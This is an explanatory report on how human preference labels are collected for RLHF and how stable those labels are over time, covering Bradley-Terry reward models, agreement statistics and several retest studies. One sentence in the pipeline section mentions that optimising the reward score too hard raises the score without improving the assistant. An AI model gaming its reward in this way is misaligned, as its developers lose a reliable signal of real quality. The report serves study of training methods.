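# How stable human preferences over AI responses are, and how the way of asking shapes them

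## How human preferences are collected for AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its responses. A person reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks to train a second model, the reward model, which can give any response a numerical score, and then trains the assistant to write responses that score highly. The method became famous with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method is appealing because nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer to an open question good, but most people can tell a good answer from a bad one when they see both.

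Annotators, the people who judge AI responses for training or evaluation, usually see each pair of responses once. A single judgment doesn't show whether an annotator would prefer the same response a week later, or if asked to rate the responses from 1 to 100 or discuss them with other people instead of choosing between the two. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied such questions in other settings for about sixty years. Research on AI responses is recent, and much of it uses small samples.

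### From a choice on the screen to a trained model

The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, gives it a prompt and samples two responses. Ideally both come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models write differently and labels on another model's text are less useful. An annotator, often a worker at a data vendor following long written instructions, then reads the pair. In Anthropic's early work towards its assistant Claude, from 2022, the annotator held a conversation with the model and chose between two candidate replies, and could also add notes and rate the conversation overall. The scale for comparing replies had eight points, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, does allow ties. For training, Anthropic reduced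 the eight points to two, and Lambert reports that other projects do the same.

Each comparison is kept only as a label recording which of two responses to a prompt the annotator preferred. The label doesn't indicate whether the preferred response is good, since both responses may contain errors.

The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score *r*, for a prompt and a response together. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of choosing response A over response B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

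$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so a score of 3 means little without the alternatives' scores. A difference of zero gives each response a 50% chance. A difference of 1.39 gives the higher-scoring response odds of about four to one, or an 80% chance, because *e* to the power 1.39 is close to 4. Doubling that difference raises the odds to about sixteen to one, or 94%.

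Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label the developer computes a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model scores A 1.39 higher than B, which corresponds to a 0.8 probability that an annotator picks A. The loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, if the annotator picks A, and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, if the annotator picks B. Training on each label pushes the score difference up if A was picked and down if B was, in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected response, which is 0.2 when A is picked and 0.8 when B is. If annotators pick A eight times in ten, the eight small pushes up and two large pushes down cancel out at a difference of 1.39, which is how binary labels produce a graded score.

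When a pair has only one label, no conflicting label offsets it, so the loss for that pair keeps falling as the difference between the two responses' scores grows, however slight the annotator's preference was. Labels on other pairs, in which similar responses won or lost, limit this growth, as does the common practice of training on the data only once.

In the last step, the assistant generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No annotator looks at these responses, so the score stands in for human approval. Optimising the score too hard raises it without improving the assistant, so developers limit how far this training can move the model. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the chosen and rejected responses, a method called direct preference optimisation. As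 *JudgmentBench* (2026) notes, both methods start from the same pairwise judgments.

### What a single label takes for granted

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the measurement model behind this procedure. It assumes that the annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the true signal where annotators disagree.

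The Bradley-Terry formula on its own requires much less. It describes how often people choose one response over another, so it allows for an annotator who wavers. If someone picks A over B 75% of the time, A's score is 1.10 higher than B's, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on so weak a preference can be defensible. The formula does not require the annotator to have a preference at all. If someone picks at random, the choices split evenly and the difference in scores is zero.

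The formula requires the odds to depend only on the two scores. If a reply wins more often when it is shown on the left, the same pair has two different probabilities, and the formula is wrong about both. A bias toward some feature of the responses themselves does not harm the fit. For example, if annotators who are asked about helpfulness reliably pick the longer reply, the scores will predict their choices very well but will measure length. The assumption that the task captures the right preference therefore comes mostly from how developers use the formula, when they treat the scores as a record of what people want.

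The standard formula for combining labels gives each response a single score for all annotators and all occasions. If half the annotators firmly prefer response A and half firmly prefer response B, the fitted difference between their scores is zero, which summarises the group even though no annotator is indifferent. Statisticians can give each annotator separate parameters, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that such extensions could account for much of the structure in inconsistent answers. They object that a richer noise model still treats an answer with no preference behind it as the same kind of thing as an answer that holds only under a particular framing of the question.

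The formula does not require developers to collect only one label per pair. If the true probability of choosing one response is 80%, about one label in five names the less favoured response as the winner, and the record does not show which labels these are. Developers who collect one label per pair assume that these errors cancel out over thousands of pairs. That seems reasonable for random variation, but not for a bias caused by the wording of the instructions, because it shifts judgments of every pair in the same direction. Lambert also questions the assumption that successive labels are independent, since labelling many examples in a row may itself change what an annotator prefers.

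Ghafouri and colleagues think that the assumptions hold reasonably well when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, have lasting views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response plausibly meet these conditions. They are concerned about judgments about values, where people may form a preference only as they answer.

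### Two public datasets

Most preference data is private. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released both the full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Researchers who want to examine annotators' answers therefore reuse a few public collections, of which HH-RLHF and PRISM appear most often in this report.

The HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") came out of the same 2022 work at Anthropic that used the eight-point screen. Each record contains a conversation with two alternative endings and shows which one the annotator chose. The records are in the form that a Bradley-Terry reward model takes as input, and they no longer show how strongly the annotator felt.

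Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including census-matched samples from the United States and the United Kingdom. They gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good response, and they linked every rating to a pseudonymous profile of the rater. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe the procedure in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. Participants first stated their priorities in a survey, rating from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that an AI model have each of eight attributes, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held up to seven conversations, some on any subject they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial topic. At the start of each conversation, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer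 from 1 to 100. Afterwards, the participant rated the top-scoring answer on seven attributes and said how much each had counted in the choice.

After dropping very short responses and conversations with only one usable response, Chen and colleagues had 29,347 rated responses from 1,396 participants. The median gap between the highest and lowest rating in a conversation was 52 points, so people did use the scale to separate responses. Four ratings also imply six pairwise choices (fewer if some are tied), so a researcher can convert PRISM's ratings into the HH-RLHF format but cannot recover ratings from HH-RLHF's choices. The PRISM data is dated, though, because Kirk and colleagues collected it in late 2023. The median response in Chen and colleagues' sample is 57 words, much shorter than the long, structured answers of current assistants.

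### Where developers still use human labels

When RLHF began, people were the only workable source of preference data, but developers now have alternatives. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution, and developers reward the model for passing. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers increasingly write rubrics for open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that an AI judge checks one by one and combines into a score. An AI model can also replace the annotator and pick the better of two responses. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about $1 or more in 2026, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a judgment by an AI model costs less than a cent.

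Developers still use human labels. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic says that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. The company does not specify whether people or models produced this data, but says that chats on which users gave feedback through the thumbs buttons may enter training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* explicitly lists human-preference data in the post-training set, and so does Google's (2026) July 2026 summary of Gemini's training data.

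These statements show that two leading developers use human labels, but they give no quantities, and Lambert regards the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. He reports that the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The reason may be his rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias, so an AI judge can be consistently wrong. The claim that human labels have little bias is more open to dispute, since Lambert himself notes that annotators tend to favor long, flattering or heavily formatted answers.

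Automated checks work only for tasks with an outcome that a program can verify, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out. For other tasks, *JudgmentBench* names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision. Rubric methods can still depend on preference labels. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains its AI judge on pairwise preference data, rewarding it when its scores reproduce the human ordering, so an unstable label can affect the assistant through the judge. Ghafouri and colleagues see human preferences as still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. If they are right, automation now handles many of the questions that have an answer key, and people are left to judge the ones on which their own answers are least likely to be settled.

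### Disagreement between people and within one person

Researchers usually check label quality by measuring inter-annotator agreement, the degree to which different people give the same answer to the same item. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews the many ways of measuring it and the conditions that distort it, including label imbalance. If 90% of all labels are "harmless", two people who assign labels blindly in that proportion will agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 85% is hardly better than chance. Many measures therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa also divides the result by the largest value it could have, which here gives 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

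Neither the agreement rate between annotators nor a fitted Bradley-Terry model shows whether a given annotator would repeat the same answer. If a large group splits evenly between responses A and B, half the group may always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, or every member may be choosing at random. In both cases, two members drawn at random agree half the time, and the Bradley-Terry model fits a difference of zero. But the split reflects real differences in taste only in the first case, where a developer might serve different users with different assistants. Asking each person again would distinguish the two cases.

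Few researchers ask the same person the same question twice. Some combine annotators' labels into one "ground truth" and others treat disagreement as information, but Shvets (2026) observes in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* that both approaches compare different people at one point in time. Shvets had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the task months later. The reader divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. One reader of ancient myths is weak evidence about people who annotate chatbot replies, but the case shows that a person can be consistent on one part of a task and inconsistent on another.

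The obstacle to testing whether annotators' preferences are stable is mostly practical. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the most widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items needed for this test, because the same annotator rarely sees the same output twice. A repeated item costs as much as a new one but adds no new pair to the training set, so a developer with a fixed budget will tend to buy the new pair. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small repeated subset would be informative. At Lambert's prices, repeating 5% of 100,000 labels would add roughly $5,000 to $50,000 to a bill of $100,000 to $1 million.

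## What asking the same question twice can show

A developer who repeats some comparisons can compute test-retest agreement, the share of repeated items that the same person answers the same way both times. If an annotator judges 100 pairs of responses in March and again in April, and picks the same response both times for 68 of them, the agreement is 68%. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff called this kind of consistency "stability" to distinguish it from agreement between people and from accuracy against a known standard.

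*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language processing research reported this kind of consistency, according to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026).

### Measures for choices and for ratings

An agreement of 68% sounds better than it is, because someone who chose at random between two responses would match their own earlier answer half the time. Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure from the previous section, works for one person's two sets of answers just as it does for two people's:

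$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the agreement expected by chance. If the researcher decides at random which response in each pair to call A, *p_e* is 0.5, and 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0.18 / 0.5, or 0.36.

Kappa suits binary choices and other unordered categories. Shvets compared the Sumerian myth reader's three runs of each myth and found an average kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries, depending on the myth, and 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels.

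On an ordered scale, such as the eight-point one that Anthropic used, a change of answer from 7 to 8 matters less than a change from 1 to 8, so weighted kappa penalises large changes more than small ones. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two answers, weighted kappa estimates the intraclass correlation, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation.

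The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical ratings, such as the 1 to 100 ratings in PRISM. In its simplest form it is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from lasting differences between the items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Suppose an annotator's long-run average ratings of different responses have a standard deviation of 20 points, and single ratings of the same response vary around its average with a standard deviation of 10. The ICC is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. If the researcher tests only responses of similar quality, whose averages have a standard deviation of 5, the same annotator with the same error gets 25 / 125, or 0.2. So an annotator can have a high ICC and still have unstable preferences between similar responses. If the errors are normally distributed, two responses whose averages differ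 by 5 points are rated in the wrong order about 36% of the time. This almost never happens for two responses 52 points apart, which is the median gap between best and worst in PRISM.

James lists six variants of the ICC, and which one is used can change the result. If someone rates three responses 40, 60 and 80 one day and 50, 70 and 90 the next, the consistency variant ignores the uniform shift and gives 1, while the absolute agreement variant gives 0.89. A developer who only wants to turn ratings into pairwise choices can ignore such a shift because it doesn't change the order of the responses.

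Reports of repeated ratings sometimes give only the average change, which is hard to interpret without the spread of the ratings. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators (eight for some of the pairs) rated pairs of model responses on five-point scales, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. The ratings may be very stable, but someone who randomly gave 80% of pairs a 4 and the rest a 5 each time, without reading the responses, would also change by only 0.32 points on average.

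### Memory, change and chance

An annotator who remembers the first answer may repeat it. If this happens on a quarter of the items, and agreement on the others is 68%, overall agreement rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68, or 76%.

Real changes in preference lower agreement. Annotators may learn something about the subject or reinterpret the task. One of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed expected this in subjective work, where a coder's understanding of the concept shifts during coding. If someone who picked response A 80% of the time in March picks B 80% of the time in April, the two answers match only 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). Memory of earlier answers can offset this drop. If an annotator repeats a quarter of the answers from memory and has reversed preferences in this way on 30% of the other items, agreement is about 68%, the same as with no memory and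 no change.

Random variation also lowers agreement. People misread a sentence, get tired or waver between two similar responses. Retesting may itself add to this variation. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* lists carelessness, distraction and slipping standards among the drawbacks of asking people to repeat work.

With a longer gap between the two occasions, people remember less of their first answers, but their preferences have more time to really change. Harvey and colleagues report that researchers haven't agreed on how long to wait. Shvets left five weeks to ten months between runs. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) kept the sessions within two weeks and tried to disguise the repeated questions. They asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions of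 60 comparisons each. Six comparisons recurred in every session, but the researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of their characteristics so that participants would be less likely to notice. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show how much participants still remembered.

In the larger study, each of the six comparisons appeared twice per session, which helps distinguish changes of mind from random errors. Random errors lower agreement within a session as much as between sessions, whereas a change of mind over several days lowers it only between sessions. This method is imperfect because people remember an answer from ten minutes ago better than one from last week.

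*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) had two annotators score the subjectivity of a set of texts for a second time. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than either annotator's did with their own old scores. Random variation alone would not normally cause this, so the annotators may have really changed, moving toward a shared understanding of the task. The choice of texts may also have contributed, because the retest set included texts picked because their first scores were more than 50 points apart. Picking texts this way favors those with unusually large errors in the first scores, which would weaken the correlation between first and later scores even if neither annotator had changed.

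### Two populations with the same agreement

Suppose that memory and real change play no part, and that an annotator picks a given response with the same probability *p* on each occasion, independently of the earlier answer. The two answers match if the annotator picks that response twice, with probability *p*², or picks the other one twice, with probability (1 − *p*)²:

$$P(\text{same answer}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

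At *p* = 0.5 this is 50%, and at *p* = 0.8 it is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, which is the agreement rate in a study described in the next section.

An annotator who picks a favourite 80% of the time on every pair would give the same answer both times on 68% of pairs, on average. So would an annotator who has no preference on 64% of the pairs, and effectively flips a coin, but has a fixed preference on the other 36%. Half of the coin flips match and so do all of the fixed answers, which gives 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36, or 68%. The political scientists Philip Converse and Christopher Achen disagreed over a similar ambiguity in changing answers to opinion surveys.

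Kappa is 0.36 in both populations, even though 36% of pairs have a fixed answer in the coin-flip population and none do in the 80/20 population. Kappa therefore can't be read as the proportion of settled preferences.

Asking a third time does not help distinguish populations with the same average agreement between two occasions. Three answers to a binary question form three pairs. All three pairs match if the answers are unanimous, and exactly one matches if they are not. If *U* is the share of items with unanimous answers, the average agreement between two occasions is *U* + (1 − *U*)/3. When that agreement is 68%, *U* is 52% for any population. For example, *U* is 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% if every item has an 80% chance of getting its more likely answer each time. It is also 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 52% if 36% of items always get the same answer and the rest are answered at random.

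This holds because the labels A and B are random, so the only information is whether the answers match. The third occasion would help a researcher who already knew the usual favourites, but normally the researcher is asking in order to find them. A favourite would lose all three times on 0.8% of items in the 80/20 population, compared with one time in eight for any response without a fixed preference behind it in the coin-flip population.

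Four occasions do separate the populations:

| Result | Every choice 80/20 | 64% coin flips, 36% fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Two occasions, same answer | 68% | 68% |
| Three occasions, unanimous | 52% | 52% |
| Four occasions, unanimous | 41% | 44% |
| Four occasions, three to one | 44% | 32% |
| Four occasions, two and two | 15% | 24% |

The two populations produce nearly the same number of unanimous items, so most of the information is in how the other items split. With 100 pairs judged four times each, a researcher should expect 44 three-to-one splits in the 80/20 population and 32 in the coin-flip population, give or take about 5 in each case. Even with 400 judgments, then, the test is fairly weak, and real answers may follow neither pattern.

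The same problem arises when averaging over people, since 68% agreement could come from annotators who are about equally consistent or from a mix of careful and careless ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators' inconsistency in the PluriHarms dataset varied by degree, with no separate groups of consistent and inconsistent people. This doesn't settle whether each person gives fixed answers to some items and random answers to others.

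### The limit on a reward model's accuracy

For a developer, the two populations differ in how well any reward model could predict the annotator's next choice. The best strategy is to predict the more likely response every time. On an item with probability *p*, this fails with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*), so the lowest possible error over all items, which statisticians call the Bayes error, is the average of that quantity:

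$$\text{best possible accuracy} = 1 - \text{mean}\big[\min(p,\,1-p)\big]$$

In the 80/20 population the best possible accuracy is 80%. In the coin-flip population it is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, or 68%. A reward model that correctly predicts 68% of an annotator's repeated choices could therefore improve by up to 12 percentage points in the first population but not at all in the second.

These are the two extremes. If items have an average agreement of *a*, and choices are independent as before, the ceiling lies between *a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2, which for 68% means between 68% and 80%. It reaches the upper end only if every item is equally uncertain. James cites a warning against treating agreement as a hard limit on a model's performance. In the 80/20 population, for example, a model that always predicts the favourite matches the annotator's choice more often than the annotator's own earlier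 answer does, because that earlier answer is sometimes the other response.

Users' own variability limits how accurately a recommender system can predict their ratings. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) discusses this limit, and the idea is older than reward models.

Estimating the ceiling from real labels is harder than calculating it from known probabilities. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses the average of several labels for each item in place of *p*. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this understates the error on average, and so overstates the ceiling. With two answers per item, the estimated error is zero when the answers match and 50% when they conflict. In both populations 32% of pairs conflict,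 so the estimated error is 0.32 × 0.5, or 16%. This puts the ceiling at 84%, higher than the true one in either population. More labels per item reduce the bias, but slowly for items near 50/50.

The stability measure of Boerstler and colleagues has a similar bias. It is the percentage of times a participant made their more frequent choice when the same comparison was repeated. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten scores 80%, although only 29 of the 45 possible pairs of those answers match (64%). Someone who chose by coin flip all ten times would score 62% on average, rather than 50%. Stability figures and agreement rates therefore need converting to a common measure before they can be compared.

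The ceiling also depends on how people gave the labels. Ushio and colleagues point to a set of small images, each labelled by about 50 people, on which a classifier made fewer errors than the supposed minimum. The people had seen shrunken, blurry images, while the original labels effectively described the full-size ones, so the new labels were less certain than the original ones the classifier had to predict. To catch such mismatches, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) proposes estimating the ceiling from half the annotators, testing the model on the other half, and treating a model that clearly beats the ceiling as a sign that something is wrong.

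Separate scores for each annotator would raise the ceiling where people firmly disagree. But Stanford AIMS Lab explains that single labels are a poor basis for such scores, because when each person answers only once per item, a lasting personal taste for that item can't be distinguished from a passing slip.

### What repetition repairs

Taking the majority of three independent answers reduces the errors of an annotator who picks a favourite 80% of the time. The favourite wins if it gets all three votes or exactly two:

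$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Three answers thus identify the favourite about 90% of the time, and five would do so 94% of the time.

Coin-flip items have no favourite, so a majority of three answers is as random as a single answer. Two separate majorities of three for each item would match 81% of the time in the 80/20 population but still only 68% in the coin-flip population. Averaging works similarly for ratings. The mean of three ratings has a third of the error variance of a single rating, which raises an ICC of 0.8 to 0.92 and one of 0.2 to 0.43.

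Repeating a question cannot remove a bias that the way of asking introduces every time. Suppose an annotator would choose the concise response 60% of the time under neutral instructions, but only 30% of the time under instructions that stress thoroughness. With the second set of instructions, a majority of three answers favors the concise response only 22% of the time, and this figure approaches zero with more repeats. The extra answers show more precisely how this annotator chooses under those instructions, but they move the label further from what neutral instructions would have produced.

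Varying the format can expose some biases. An annotator might pick the left-hand response 80% of the time regardless of its content. If the layout stays the same, test-retest agreement is 68%, the same as for someone with a real 80/20 preference on every pair. If the researcher swaps the sides the second time, agreement falls to 32%. Averaging over both orders cancels this bias, and Stanford AIMS Lab recommends doing this for AI judges.

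Swapping sides does not remove a bias toward some property of a response, because the property moves with the response. Harvey and colleagues use the standard distinction between reliability, which is how far a measurement repeats itself, and validity, which is how far it measures what it is meant to measure. They warn that annotators can agree with one another while all misunderstanding the concept in the same way. One annotator can likewise give the same answer twice while misunderstanding the concept both times.

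An annotator who always picks the longer answer would pass every test in this section, with 100% test-retest agreement and a kappa of 1 in any layout and after any delay. Whether the labels are valid depends on what the developer wanted to know. Length may be a fair guide to which answer covers a subject more fully, but if the question was which answer is more helpful, this annotator would still choose a padded answer over a short, correct one.

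## How often people change their answers

Few researchers have retested people's choices between AI responses, and their samples are small. The most direct figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember things about their users. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response both times in 51 (68%). Researchers have also retested larger groups on other choices, such as which patient should receive a kidney, and those results help show whether 68% is unusual.

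### Comparing the same two responses after three days

The full study had 87 participants, all from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to produce a personal profile and a list of recent queries, then added notes about events of the past month. For each query, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one response with access to nine of these notes and another without. Participants said which response they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". One participant had asked when to set aside time for a presentation due the next day. The response with memory put the main block of work at noon, because the profile described noon as this person's most productive time. The participant rated the response without memory much better.

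Preferences were split almost evenly across the whole sample. When the researchers told the models to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the response with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%, and called the two about the same in the rest. An even split could mean that people wanted different things or that they were choosing at random. The retest offers some evidence on this, because it repeated 75 comparisons in which participants had initially preferred one side. They chose the same side again 68% of the time. If they had answered at random, choosing "about the same" 18% of the time as in the main data, they would have done so only 41% of the time. This suggests that at least some of them had lasting preferences.

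The 68% figure is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval would run from 57% to 77% if the 75 comparisons were independent, but ten people made about seven or eight each, and some people are probably more consistent than others. Even a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person would widen the interval to roughly 54% to 82%. If the ten who returned were more diligent than the other 77, agreement in the full group would be lower.

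The selection of pairs may also have raised agreement. An AI model picked 15 of about 100 candidate queries for each participant, choosing those where memory changed the response most. In ordinary RLHF, both responses often come from the same model with the same information, so they may be more alike and the choice between them less stable.

The researchers counted an answer as unchanged only if the participant preferred the same response again, so moving from "A slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a change, just as moving to B did. They don't report how many of the 24 changed answers were of each kind. If 12 were moves to "about the same", participants picked a side both times in 63 comparisons and picked the same side in 51 of those, or 81%. The distinction matters for training because a reversal gives the developer the opposite label, while a tie gives no label.

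Participants who had called a response "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". Strong preferences are probably more stable than weak ones, but this retest is too small to show it. Even if all comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap runs from about −7 to +37 points. The counting method also makes weak preferences look less stable, because a one-step shift toward "about the same" counts as a change for "slightly better" but not for "much better", which only drops to "slightly better".

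The researchers nevertheless relied on this gap when they chose the data for their reward model. Of the 673 judgments that favoured one side, they kept only the 291 strong ones. The model then correctly predicted 72.8% of these preferences for participants outside its training data, which the researchers describe as approaching the test-retest consistency of 73.9%. But that consistency figure is a loose benchmark. It comes from only 46 comparisons, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%. Even if the rate were exactly 73.9%, a perfect model could reach up to 85% (ignoring ties) under the previous section's formula for the ceiling.

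Consistency alone would also be a poor target for a model. The researchers had GPT-5.2 judge the same 291 pairs twice, swapping the positions of the two responses, and it chose the same response in 77.7% of pairs. But its combined judgments matched the participants' choices only 58.1% of the time, and it chose the response with memory far more often than they did.

### Returning to PRISM participants after two years

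In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to the people whose ratings make up the PRISM dataset. In late 2023, these people had written a few sentences of instructions on how an AI model should always behave. In September 2025, about 22 months later, 530 of the original 1,500 took part in a new experiment. At the end they saw their old instructions, and 488 of them (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that these still represented their preferences. Their habits had changed much more, with the share who used language models daily rising from 5.3% to 32.3%.

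Participants could then edit the old text until it reflected what they now wanted, and 248 of them (46.8%) did. Because 488 of the 530 participants endorsed their old answer, at least 206 must have both endorsed and edited it. The average edit was 121 characters. Some people only corrected their spelling or phrasing, while others softened, removed or replaced a rule. Character counts are a crude measure of how much someone's view has changed, because adding the word "not" can reverse a rule with only four characters.

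Asking people whether they still agree with an old answer is a weaker test of stability than asking them the question again. People who see what they wrote don't need to have kept the same view in mind, and agreeing takes less effort than explaining what has changed. Many people also like to appear consistent, and hardly anyone would disown an instruction to be honest or unbiased. Someone could endorse "keep answers short" in both years and still pick the longer of two responses each time. In the memory study, by contrast, participants judged specific responses again without seeing their earlier choices.

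Asking people to write their instructions from scratch in 2025 would have been a harder test, perhaps too hard. People mention different things on different days, so someone could write two quite different sets of instructions and still agree with every line of both. The 92% is best read as an upper limit on how many people had kept the same general wishes, and it is weak evidence about their choices between particular responses.

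Kirk and colleagues also sorted the topics in the instructions into 20 groups and compared 2023 with 2025. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. But in 2025 participants could edit their 2023 instructions or leave them unchanged, so most topics would carry over unless someone deleted them.

The same experiment gives some evidence of how consistent people are within a single sitting. Participants talked to four models side by side, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. The highest-rated model also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Kendall's tau between the ratings and the ranking averaged 0.57, where 1 means the two orderings agree on every pair of models and −1 means they disagree on every pair. If ties were rare, the ratings and the ranking agreed on about 79% of pairs.

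Participants rated and ranked the same conversations in the same part of the trial, so their preferences had little time to change. The mismatch must come mostly from random variation or from the switch between rating and ranking, and the design can't separate the two. If people contradict themselves on a fifth of pairs within minutes, much of the 32% disagreement after three days in the memory study could have arisen without anyone changing their mind.

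Kirk and colleagues also trained models on the 2023 ratings, which allows an indirect test of whether those ratings captured lasting preferences. One model learned from all participants' ratings together, and another also learned a short numerical profile for each person. In 2025 the participants, who didn't know which model was which, rated the pooled model 4.33 points higher than the original model on the 100-point scale and the personalised one 5.78 points higher. So the old ratings still predicted some of what people liked two years later. Most of what they predicted was common to the whole group, and part of it was a liking for longer responses, which both trained models wrote. The personal profiles added about 1.5 points, which is weak evidence that individual tastes persisted, although a better method of personalisation might have found more.

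### Judging a property of a response

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, eight annotators rated how similar two responses were, rather than which one they preferred. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time in each round, with at least 12 other items in between, so the gap was minutes rather than days. The annotators repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning, and their ratings never changed by more than one point on the five-point scale.

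Two different annotators' ratings were within one point of each other in 78% of comparisons for overall similarity, 84% for form and 82% for meaning. When the same person rated an item twice, the two ratings were always within one point. There were only 24 repeats, but the true share is unlikely to be much below 86%. After correction for chance, annotators agreed with one another least about meaning, but they repeated their own ratings of meaning at least as consistently as their ratings of form and overall similarity. Low agreement between annotators is therefore not a reliable sign that individual annotators are inconsistent.

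Similarity seems easier to judge consistently than preference. It is a property of the two texts, and these annotators had worked examples and written definitions for all five points of the scale, while the participants in the memory study had to say what they wanted. But the two studies can't show that preferences are less stable, because one had a gap of minutes and the other of three days, and repeating an exact rating is a stricter test than returning to the same side. A fair comparison would have the same people judge similarity and preference for the same pairs, then repeat both judgments after the same delay.

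Retest figures can be compared with how well an outsider predicts someone's preferences. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations between 11 participants and various AI models. For each reply, the participant compared the original response, an alternative and a version they had written themselves. In a pilot, three annotators tried to predict these choices for seven of the conversations. The best was right on 72.2% of pairs and the worst on 50.0%, the rate expected from guessing. The best annotator therefore predicted other people's choices about as well as the ten people in the memory study predicted their own. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, because an annotator may be able to spot which version the participant wrote. But the result does raise the possibility that a developer learns little more from a person's own earlier label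 than from a careful outsider's guess.

Annotators also change their answers when they label text for other purposes. In exploratory experiments, Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language processing tasks. It is hard to say whether this is typical, because so few of the papers in their review report a consistency rate. The reported rates may also be higher than usual, since researchers have more reason to publish a high rate than a low one.

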